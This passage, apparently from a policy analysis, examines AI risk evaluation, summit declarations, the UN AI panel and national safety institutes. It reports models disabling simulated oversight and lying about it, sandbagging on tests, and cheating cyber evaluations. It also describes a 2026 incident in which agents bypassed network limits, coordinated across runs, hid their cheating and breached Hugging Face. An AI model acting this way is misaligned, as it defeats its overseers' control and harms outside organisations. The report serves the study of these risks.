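The test is even less relevant to sexual images made without consent, because the victim suffers whether or not people know the image is fake. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% reported that someone had made such images of them. Victims of fraud and abuse are often reluctant to come forward, so reported cases probably understate the problem. Although this is a risk of malicious use, a good survey would contribute more to understanding it than a capability test.

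### Malfunctions and the limits of staged tests

Reliability tests count errors over many ordinary requests, because someone relying on a model for medical advice needs to know how it usually behaves, not the best it can do, which is what an attacker looks for. SimpleQA Verified, for example, uses short factual questions to measure how dependably a model recalls facts. In one medical study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the questions. Such errors had generally become less common by the end of 2025, so the percentage should not be taken as an estimate for current models.

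Developers can run these tests before release at little cost. But an error rate applies only to the kind of question in the test. In actual use, patients leave out symptoms, lawyers ask about obscure precedents, and agents work through long tasks in which one early mistake can spoil all the later steps. Some failures, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only once people use the system.

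Loss of control is harder to test for because it has not happened. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions that would make it possible: an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them against human control, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. Testers can measure the capabilities, for example by checking whether a model can copy itself to new computers or complete long tasks unaided. At the end of 2025, AI systems did not have the abilities that loss of control would require. That assessment predates the cyber results of 2026, which are relevant because cyber skills could help a system resist being shut down.

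Researchers look for the second condition by staging a situation and watching what the model does. Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave models a goal, told them to pursue it at all costs, and then let them discover that someone planned to replace them. Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when questioned. The experiment shows that the behaviour is possible, but it provides little evidence of how often it would occur without such a forceful instruction. No one has a representative sample of the situations in which the behaviour would matter.

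The third condition depends on how the model is used rather than on the model itself. It matters whether a company later connects the system to a power grid or a bank, which accounts the system can open, and which actions it can take without approval. The same model could be harmless as a customer service chatbot but dangerous if it controls a cloud computing platform. Testers can try some of these arrangements before release, but they cannot know which ones customers will choose.

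The two kinds of test overlap. Testing for loss of control requires both capability and propensity tests, and a test designed for one purpose can uncover something else. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses a malfunction that occurred in July 2026 during a routine evaluation of how models' cyberattack abilities might help criminals. AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

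### Harm that appears after release

Economists study AI's impact on the labour market by tracking jobs and pay. Several research groups compared younger and older workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, those with many tasks that AI could perform or assist with. They found that since late 2022, employment had fallen among early-career workers but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. However, according to Bengio and colleagues, national studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI exposure or adoption and overall employment.

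These findings are compatible, since losses among a small group of young workers can be too small to show up in a national total. But they leave the cause uncertain. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, and most of the studies have no record of which employers actually used it. Companies may also have hired fewer juniors for reasons unrelated to AI that affected the same occupations. Effects can also differ between skills. After ChatGPT came out, demand on one online freelance market fell sharply for easily replaced skills such as translation but rose by 24% for machine learning programming.

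None of this evidence could have existed before ChatGPT's release. Economists also can't easily attribute the changes to a particular model, because employers use several models and replace them often. Even a safety institute with access to every new model would not have the data to answer the question.

Research on human autonomy also takes time. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. The decline could be lasting, or it could disappear after a few weeks of practice. Testing the software beforehand would have measured how well it found tumours, but not its effect on the doctors.

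It is also hard to tell whether companion apps cause loneliness. Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 404 regular users, who most often said they kept using the apps out of enjoyment and curiosity. Several studies link heavy use to loneliness, while others find that chatbots relieve loneliness or make no measurable difference. Lonely people may turn to the apps more, which would produce the same link even if the apps did no harm.

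The companies hold much of the data that could help settle such questions. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, or about a million of its 700 million weekly users at the time. Outside researchers have little access to the conversations, so they cannot easily check the estimate or follow these users over time.

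### Can proxies bring systemic risks into the laboratory?

Some parts of these risks can be tested experimentally. In one randomised study of automation bias, 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. A developer could repeat the experiment with a new product before release and compare designs to see which makes people check more carefully.

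In another experiment, 1,506 participants wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions leaned to one side. After five minutes, their views had moved 13 percentage points towards the assistant's, and fewer than 30% had noticed the slant. An ordinary writing tool might influence many users like this without anyone intending it, so the experiment is as relevant to autonomy as to malicious persuasion.

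Some propensity tests relevant to autonomy need no volunteers. Researchers can measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. They have also asked three leading chatbots questions about suicide. All three refused the most dangerous requests but differed on medium-risk questions. Researchers can use such results to find weaknesses in how a model treats vulnerable people before many of them use it, but not to determine whether months of conversation will leave someone more isolated.

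For the labour market, the nearest proxy is a benchmark of real paid work. It can show in which occupations AI is becoming a plausible substitute for people, and Bengio and colleagues accept it as a rough guide to where effects may appear. But two occupations with the same score could be affected in opposite ways, depending on which parts of the work AI takes over. If it takes over the expert parts, more people become able to do the job, so employment can grow while wages fall. If it takes over the simple parts, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages can rise while employment falls.

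Experiments with workers come closer to real conditions, but they also find smaller gains outside the laboratory. AI usually raises productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. A productivity gain does not determine what happens to jobs. An employer whose staff can do more may sell more and hire, or keep output the same and dismiss people, depending on demand for the product, which no one can measure by testing the model.

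Proxies are therefore more convincing for risks to human autonomy than for risks to employment. An experimenter can directly observe a person relying too much on a model. Unemployment results from the decisions of many firms and customers, which a benchmark doesn't include.

### The evaluation gap

Even where a test exists, a system's performance in it before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky the system will be in the real world, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap."

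Sometimes a test does not measure what it is supposed to measure. A model may find a shortcut to the right option in a multiple-choice question, or it may have seen the questions during training, in which case a high score can reflect memory more than skill. The first Key Update cites an analysis of a popular set of programming problems in which up to 35% of models' text matched the benchmark word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks.

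A well-made benchmark can also miss a fault that matters in use. Researchers trained several language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that the warmer models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions.

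Finally, a test that finds no problems covers only a small part of how the public will use the model. For example, safeguards that stop a harmful request may fail when a user rephrases it in the past tense.

The gap can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The laboratory trial in biology suggests that knowledge tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice in practice. Pre-release cyber tests have sometimes underestimated what a model can do, and outside teams got more out of it by using better supporting software. A model that gets stuck halfway through an attack may also need only a small hint, which a human criminal could give but the test doesn't include.

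Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which adds to the uncertainty. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. All five models that AISI examined for cheating in cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Training against such behaviour has reduced it, but can also make models better at hiding it.

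A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines tests for malfunctions more than tests for malicious use. If a model breaks into a network under fair conditions, it has the ability, whether or not it recognised the test. A failure is less informative, since the model may have held back. Even a good result on a propensity test is doubtful, because the test is meant to show how the model behaves when it does not think anyone is checking. Test results are therefore hardest to trust for loss of control, which is also the risk with the least field data.

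### How ease of testing steers the choice of subjects

A body that only tests models will favour malicious use and malfunctions over systemic risks, whatever the Report says. A cyber test yields a result about one model, and the developer can respond by adding safeguards or delaying the release. Employment statistics describe a whole economy some months later, and no single developer can act on them. The cyber test result is therefore more useful to a body that advises on new models.

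Under the longer 2025 list, testing would still have favored risks that show up in a model's answers. Market concentration and the global research divide, which the 2026 Report dropped, don't show up there, and neither does unemployment. The 2026 Report also dropped social bias, which is easier to test than loss of control because a tester can give a model the same job application under different names and compare the replies. The Report's categories therefore do not simply follow what is measurable.

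Ease of testing only partly explains the testers' choices. The limits of testing exclude some risks from the start, but among the rest, testers seem to put the most effort into those they expect to be most severe. Biological trials are slow, expensive and legally awkward, but researchers still run them, presumably because an engineered pandemic could kill so many people. Chemical weapons have received less attention in evaluations than biological ones, according to Bengio and colleagues, although a tester could examine a model's chemical knowledge in much the same way.

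This makes the Report's influence harder to trace. If a safety institute tests for cyberattacks and the Report lists them, that is weak evidence that the Report led to the testing, because an institute that had never seen the Report would also have good reasons to test for them. Stronger evidence would be an institute starting new work on a hard-to-test risk after the Report had drawn attention to it.

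The preference for testable risks can also affect what people worry about, because the press reports dramatic test scores but not missing datasets. Bengio told Transformer in 2026 that too little attention goes to the possibility that companies will use AI to create monopolies, or that politicians will use it to tighten their hold on power. Neither is among the Report's eight risks or would show up in a test of a model. To study them, or the two systemic risks still on the list, an institute would need economists, social scientists, and access to usage data that the companies now largely keep private.

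## What did the summits and the United Nations take from the Report?

Governments commissioned the Report and had the chance to act on it at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026. A summit text could mention the Report without promising anything, endorse it and promise to use its findings, or adopt its three categories as a basis for governments' own plans. Of the texts from Bletchley Park, Seoul and New Delhi, one gives the Report a qualified endorsement and none adopts the categories.

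### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They named these risks at the frontier of AI:

- deliberate misuse of the most capable models
- unintended problems of control, in which a model departs from what people intend
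- harm in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, which especially concerned them
- disinformation and similar risks that frontier AI may amplify

The 2026 Report cites this declaration to justify its focus on emerging risks, and the signatories considered it "especially urgent" to understand the frontier risks better. But they also called human rights, fairness, bias and privacy critically important, so the declaration would equally justify an edition that covered bias and privacy.

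The declaration does not mention the Report. Its signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and a separate statement set up the Report a day later and presented it as part of that commitment. From the start, the UK government also expected the Report to inform the UN's advisory body on AI.

The signatories said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through evaluations. Governments planned to work on metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise, but none committed to testing for a particular risk. According to *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies agreed on the summit's second day to back joint work on testing the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks, before and after release. China was not in this group. The new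 UK safety institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due the following year.

These plans predate the Interim Report by six months, and so does the outline of its categories. On the summit's first day, separate roundtables discussed misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society, according to the chairs' summaries in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023). Misuse corresponds to the Report's category of malicious use, and integration into society roughly to systemic risks. The Report places loss of control under malfunctions. The roundtable on society also discussed crime and election disruption, which the Report places under malicious use. Still, the Report probably refined a division that governments were already using.

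The same roundtable asked for model evaluations that include "societal metrics" and account for how people use AI in practice. Such evaluations would have extended testing towards the systemic risks, but the declaration contains no comparable request.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Interim Report came out in time for the second summit, where it received the strongest endorsement in any of these texts. The EU and ten countries, including the United States, adopted the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). In an annex on the science of AI safety, the leaders stated their intention to "leverage and promote" a common scientific understanding through assessments such as the Report, and to use it to guide and align their policies "where appropriate", which left each government to decide when to do so. The main text does not name the Report.

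The annex also mentions creating evaluations jointly and an ambition to form an international network, which safety institutes later joined. The leaders did not connect these plans to the Report. They left the subjects of the joint evaluations open rather than asking for evaluations of the risks the Report listed or the gaps it had identified.

The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more reserved. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they "note" the publication of the Interim Report, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging it without approving its content. They also look forward to the full edition and resolve to advance future reports on AI risk. China did not sign the statement.

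The ministers were more specific about the risks themselves. They named two kinds of ability that could make a model a severe risk:

- It could meaningfully help non-state actors, such as terrorists, to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons.
- It could evade human oversight by circumventing safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human approval.

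In the Report's terms, the first is malicious use and the second is loss of control. For the second, the ministers wrote of a model's "capability or propensity", which covers both what a model can do and what it tends to do.

The ministers probably did not take this short list from the Interim Report, which covered thirteen risks in no order of priority and found too little scientific work to assess chemical weapons. The ministers named chemical weapons anyway. The 2025 Report added them later, so it cannot have been the ministers' source, though it may have added them for reasons unrelated to the ministers' list. The ministers' severe risks also leave out cyberattacks, which had their own section in the Interim Report and were prominent at Bletchley.

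None of the Report's systemic risks were on the list either. The ministers discussed the environment, copyright and the digital divide as policy matters, under the headings of innovation and inclusivity, and did not propose to measure any of them in a model.

For the severe risks, they planned to identify thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous without safeguards, and to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. They also planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines through their safety institutes. There was no penalty for failing to follow through, but these plans came closer to a testing agenda than anything in the Report, which is not allowed to recommend one. AI companies also made testing commitments at the same summit.

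### Paris and New Delhi

The 2025 Report appeared shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, where safety was no longer the main subject. According to Business Standard (2025), fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The summit called for urgent action on inequality and for helping developing countries build their AI capacity.

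These concerns overlap with the 2025 Report's section on the global research divide, but that is poor evidence of influence because participants at Bletchley had discussed global inequality before any edition existed. The two refusals probably mattered more for testing. Both countries had announced safety institutes by November 2023, and a statement that neither signed could do little to direct those institutes' work. The UK still housed the Report's secretariat afterward, so a government's refusal to sign a summit text does not show that it opposes the Report.

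The February 2026 summit in New Delhi was the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration has far more endorsers than the earlier ones. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists the EU, a UN agricultural fund and 87 countries, this time including the United States, the United Kingdom and China.

They agreed on much less about risk. The declaration contains no list of risks and does not mention the Report, although the 2026 edition had come out earlier that month. Its seven themes include access to computing resources, skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. The part on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a platform called the Trusted AI Commons, which collects tools, benchmarks and best practices. A safety institute might find this material useful, but the declaration does not require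 any government to contribute to the platform or run a test.

It may have been easier to get so many signatures for a text that named no specific risks. But India had also chosen different priorities for the summit, in line with the emphasis on inclusion in its minister's foreword to the 2026 Report.

On 20 February, the day after the declaration, Bengio did discuss the Report elsewhere on the programme with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Bengio singled out AI agents that work for long periods, hold login credentials, use the internet and interact with one another. Teo had chaired the 2023 Bletchley roundtable on loss of control. Its conclusion that AI systems were relatively easy to control, because they needed human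 prompts and generally failed at long plans, was out of date a little over two years later.

The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, has no declaration yet.

### The United States and the 2026 Report

The United States promised to promote the Report when it signed the Seoul annex. It nominated a panel member for the 2025 edition but not for the 2026 edition, and it does not appear to have explained publicly why it declined to sign the final version.

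The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in the same month that the 2026 Report came out without its support. A general reluctance to sign international statements on AI would fit its refusal to sign in Paris, but it fits this endorsement less well. The New Delhi declaration lists no risks and relies on voluntary measures, whereas the Report is largely about risks. American officials may have objected to that focus, but this is a guess based on which documents the United States backed.

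The American withdrawal probably had little effect on the Report's content, since no government has a veto and American companies still reviewed the draft. It may have a greater effect on how the Report is used, because panel members agree to promote the findings in their own countries, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, no longer has a member to do so.

### The UN's scientific panel

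In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up its own scientific body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio is one of its two co-chairs. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so its members, like the Report's writers, inform governments without telling them what to do. The panel covers only non-military AI, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

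The panel published the preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. If a third edition of the Report comes out for that summit, governments will receive two reviews in quick succession from groups that Bengio leads or co-leads.

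The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI arranges its findings in seven domains. It did not adopt the Report's categories, although Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both the panel and the Report. The table lists each domain beside the entries in the Report that are closest to it in subject.

| UN panel's domain | Closest entries in the Report |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | None among the risks |
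| Societal applications in science, health, education and agriculture | None among the risks |
| Economic implications | Labour market impacts; market concentration (until 2025) |
| Security, systems and environment | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks; environment (until 2025) |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Influence and manipulation; bias and privacy (until 2025) |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | Risks to human autonomy; AI-generated content |
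| Management, governance and reliability | Reliability challenges |

The UN domains are organised by the areas of life that AI affects, for good or ill, while the Report's categories are organised by how harm comes about, so one domain can contain several of the Report's categories. Under security and the environment, for example, a hacker's attack appears alongside the electricity consumption of ordinary data centres. This grouping helps a ministry locate the findings that concern it, but it is less helpful to a tester, who needs to know whether to look for a dangerous ability, a bad tendency or an effect on society.

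The UN's scope is also wider. Its domains can cover the environment, human rights and other subjects that the Report dropped in 2026, which supports the Report's explanation that a narrower edition would complement the panel's work. Loss of control has no heading of its own, but the panel discussed it in the preliminary report. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The panel then made loss of control the subject of its first thematic brief because of an incident that became public two weeks after the preliminary report.

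### The breach of Hugging Face's systems

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. It had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that OpenAI had been evaluating how well the models could exploit vulnerable software. The models went beyond the software in the test, hacked the infrastructure around it, got out and broke into Hugging Face. The immediate consequences were limited.

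The problems had begun earlier and went beyond a single escape. In its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the September brief, the UN panel describes several kinds of unauthorised behaviour in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations between May and July:

- The agents bypassed restrictions on their network access.
- They communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.
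- They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it.
- They compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and on an independent investigation by METR, the evaluation organisation.

In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Bengio said people could lose control of an AI system when three conditions are met: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intend), it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings give it the opportunity. He said all three had now come together in a real system. These conditions are almost the same as those in the 2026 Report, which makes them the clearest common ground between the Report and the UN's work. But Bengio attributed the idea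 to researchers in general, and he leads both the Report and the UN panel, so the similarity does not show that a separate group of scientists took the idea from the Report.

The brief seems to conflict with the 2026 Report's statement that AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. They differ partly because the Report describes AI systems at the end of 2025. By the following summer, models could break out of a test and into another company's systems, so the Report's statement is a weaker guide to current models.

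The definitions of loss of control also differ. The Report's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. The UN definition, from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, requires only that people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt a system that acts on its own. The situation does not have to be hard to reverse, so a temporary failure can qualify. OpenAI's agents evaded their restrictions for weeks, which fits the UN definition fairly well, but the activity was then stopped, so the incident does not meet the Report's definition.

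The panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and it warned that stopping these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The incident is strong evidence that a harmful tendency can appear outside a staged experiment, and evidence of that kind was lacking when the 2026 Report came out. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI system could permanently resist human efforts to stop it.

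The communication between runs may be the most practical finding for testers, because someone who examines one model in one run could miss behaviour that emerges only when several agents exchange information. The panel concluded that the challenge for governance is moving from AI models to AI agents, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle failures, for example by reporting incidents and submitting to independent scrutiny. It left the choice to decision-makers and did not recommend new tests.

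### Misalignment or negligence?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute that the incident was mainly about AI systems with goals of their own. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. On their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They see the important questions as who built and deployed the system, and why its security was so weak.

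Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The brief states that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind, but elsewhere the panel's members wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues regard the agents' text as plausible output based on training data and context, not as evidence of motives. They fear that describing the agents as culprits takes the blame off the company.

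Their criticism of the wording is fair, because a sentence in a model's written reasoning is weak evidence of why the model acted. But the case for a misaligned goal also rests on the agents' actions. They bypassed restrictions and tried to conceal their cheating, and an evaluator needs to know about that tendency whatever explains it. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The two sides agree on much of what happened but disagree about which cause deserves more attention.

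The disagreement is also about the remedy. According to Tucker and colleagues, the brief mentions legal liability as an established way to make companies bear the cost of unsafe activity, but adds that it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one firm. The critics reply that corporate misconduct already justifies action, so governments need not rely on contested scenarios of catastrophe.

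The Report's categories cannot settle this dispute, because a malfunction can still be the developer's fault. But the answer affects what governments should examine. If the main problem was the models' tendencies, safety institutes need better propensity tests. If it was careless security, inspectors should examine how companies contain and monitor models during testing, which the Report's list of risks does not include. The three conditions are compatible with both explanations, because a developer shapes the model's goals in training and also builds the environment it runs in.

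## What do national institutes test, and does it match the Report?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for all four of the Report's malicious-use risks and for loss of control. It studies human autonomy through surveys and trials with volunteers, and does little work on AI's effects on jobs. It explains these choices by citing the severity of the risks and national security, and does not mention the Report. The United States gave its institute a narrower remit in 2025. Both countries belong to an international network that has run joint tests, mainly to learn how institutes in different countries can get comparable results.

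### How the UK institute chooses its subjects

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, which the trade association techUK (2025) described as recently published in May 2025, covers six areas of risk:

- Cyber misuse: people use AI to support or carry out attacks on computer systems.
- Dual-use science: people misuse AI systems that are highly capable at scientific tasks.
- Criminal misuse: AI supports a range of other crimes.
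- Autonomous systems: misuse of AI escalates out of control, or a system takes harmful action without meaningful human oversight.
- Societal resilience: new risks emerge as frontier AI spreads and interacts with the economy and society.
- Human influence: someone uses AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people, or to influence them without their noticing.

The institute looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, and for risks that the most advanced AI makes particularly bad. It also considers whether a government-backed research body is best placed to provide solutions. It may change its list of risks as it hears from governments, society and the national security community about how severe and common new risks are.

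Anyone applying these criteria could arrive at much the same list without reading the Report. The six areas also cut across the Report's categories. "Autonomous systems" combines malicious use with malfunctions, because it covers both AI systems that escape control after people misuse them and systems that cause harm unprompted. "Dual-use science" was the Interim Report's name for biological risks, and AISI kept using it after the 2025 Report switched to "biological and chemical attacks". "Societal resilience" is the closest match to a Report category, systemic risk, because both are defined by widespread deployment.

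The institute's staff could have absorbed the Report's view of the risks without citing it, because the institute and the Report are closely connected. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, presented the Interim Report as one of the institute's own products, alongside its tests and its open-source testing software, Inspect. He also listed Bengio as a member of the institute's external advisory board, so Bengio could equally have absorbed the staff's view. However, the institute had published a list of its planned tests in February 2024, three months before the Interim Report came out.

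### The UK drops bias

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the stated goal to "explore all the risks", including social harms, according to eWeek. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government also added a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

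In a statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, the government said the institute would concentrate on "the most serious risks" and no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications (UK Parliament, 2025). His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He added that others were already dealing with bias and freedom of speech.

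How much this changed in practice is unclear. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Hogarth said its focus "from the start has been on security", in a statement quoted by Raywood. The early tests partly support them. In April 2024, the institute tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, but ran no separate tests for bias, so its testing narrowed less than its written remit.

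Some reporters thought the cuts went further. Fortune (2025) asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on societal risks or on future AI getting out of control. Both subjects were in the research agenda a few months later, so the government had removed only bias and free speech from the remit.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that a range of harms could now go unaddressed. He told Fortune that AI systems can "amplify social and political biases", causing concrete harm and discrimination. His wording closely resembles that of the 2025 Report, published about two weeks earlier, which has a full section on bias.

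The UK government removed bias from its institute's remit just after Bengio had listed it in the Report as a well-established harm, even though the Report's secretariat worked largely inside the institute. This timing is some of the best evidence that the Report has limited influence on the institute. A year later, the Report no longer covered bias either.

Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation argued in ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) that AISI already focused too much on "narrow AI risk". She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would collect best practices for using AI. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more worried about AISI's new partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It warned that frontier models have security flaws, so using them in defence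 can endanger national security. Neither the Report's list nor AISI's has a separate heading for that risk.

### The American remit

The US Commerce Department made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in rival countries' AI systems.

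The word "demonstrable" is in tension with the Report's evidence dilemma, that governments may have to act before anyone can demonstrate a danger. Loss of control was the clearest example of such a danger in 2025. It was not among the examples in CAISI's new remit, but that list was not complete, so CAISI was free to test for other risks.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek reflects these priorities. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives. The Report also treats hijacked agents as a concern, but it doesn't compare rival countries' AI systems for security purposes.

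The EU's AI Office differs from the national institutes because it enforces the AI Act, which has its own definition of systemic risk.

### The eight risks and the institutes

The table compares the 2026 Report's eight risks with AISI's published work, CAISI's 2025 remit and the international network's joint tests. The network also includes institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. "Not named" means only that the Commerce Department did not give the risk as an example.

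| Risk in the 2026 Report | UK (AISI) | US (CAISI's 2025 remit) | Joint tests, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | Partly tested | Not named | Partly tested |
| Influence and manipulation | Tested with volunteers | Foreign influence only | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Tested | Named | Tested |
| Biological and chemical risks | Tested | Named | Absent |
| Reliability challenges | Partly tested | Not named | Tested |
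| Loss of control | Tested | Not named | Absent |
| Labour market impacts | Largely absent | Not named | Absent |
| Risks to human autonomy | Studied by surveys and trials | Not named | Absent |

The UK column matches the Report well for malicious use and loss of control, but poorly for the labour market. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarises two years of tests on more than 30 systems, explains that the institute looks for effects on society that are closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". Job losses are one of these diffuse effects.

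AISI says its Societal Resilience Team monitors the use of frontier AI in different settings and advises the UK government on the risks. In one study, researchers classified more than 1,000 finance-related tools that let AI agents use outside services. New tools increasingly allowed agents to carry out transactions such as asset transfers, with the sharpest rise between June and July 2025. The findings are relevant to the Report's concerns about unreliable agents, but they don't show whether bank employees are losing their jobs.

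The UK agenda has no separate area for reliability, although AISI tests parts of it. AISI has checked the accuracy of the claims models make when they try to persuade people, and in April 2026 it published work on reducing sycophancy. Reliability failures, such as giving a patient a wrong answer about a drug, are therefore more central to the Report than to AISI's work.

### Criminal requests

The entry for AI-generated content and criminal activity is only a partial match. AISI worked with other government bodies to write requests for technical help with crimes. Some were openly harmful, such as asking how to embezzle from a company without auditors noticing, while others could also have had a lawful purpose. Researchers reworded or repeated the requests to make a larger set and put them to a range of models. Another language model then graded each reply as substantial help, insubstantial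 help or a refusal.

The test helps developers find gaps in a model's training to refuse, but it doesn't measure whether an answer would help someone embezzle more successfully. The early versions also used only text and single requests, while the corresponding section of the Report is largely about cloned voices, fake images and sexual material made without consent. The institute planned to add tests of audio, images and video, to compare people who have AI help with people who only have internet search, and to explore ways to combat child sexual abuse material.

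### Cyberattacks

Within about a year, models in AISI's cyber tests went from struggling with the early stages of an attack to solving AISI's hardest test. The Trends Report, published in December 2025 according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), describes a simulated network with nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark the stages of an attack. The researchers gave results for the first three. Models were improving on the easiest, but success rates for the other two remained low.

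In November 2026, two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network so far, in every completed run. Constantin reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many of the practices that security experts recommend for real companies.

The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Computing costs this low would hardly deter a criminal, so preventing misuse depends heavily on the models' safeguards, which AISI had switched off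 for the test.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A test that every strong model passes cannot show which is more dangerous, so the institute will need a harder range to keep measuring progress.

Safeguards are hardest to maintain on models that people can download, and these models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current gap holds, a downloadable model could have skills like GPT-6.2 Astra's by the middle of 2027. This extrapolates from only a few models, but it suggests that governments have months rather than years to prepare.

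### Biology and chemistry

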